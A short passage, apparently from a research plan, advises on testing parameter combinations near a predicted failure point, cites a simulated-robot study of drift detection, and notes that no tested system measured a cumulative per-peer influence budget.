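The researchers could use fewer runs by testing every combination a few times and then concentrating on those near the predicted point of failure. In Hong's study of simulated robots, drift went from almost never being detected to almost always being detected within a narrow range, which suggests why the researchers should look closely there. The final figures should come from new runs, because reporting the same runs used to choose the most interesting combinations would exaggerate the results.

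None of the tests described in this section measured a cumulative influence budget. The earlier arXiv searches found no published system with such a budget for each peer, but they were searches for systems rather than tests, so they can't rule out that someone has already tested one.
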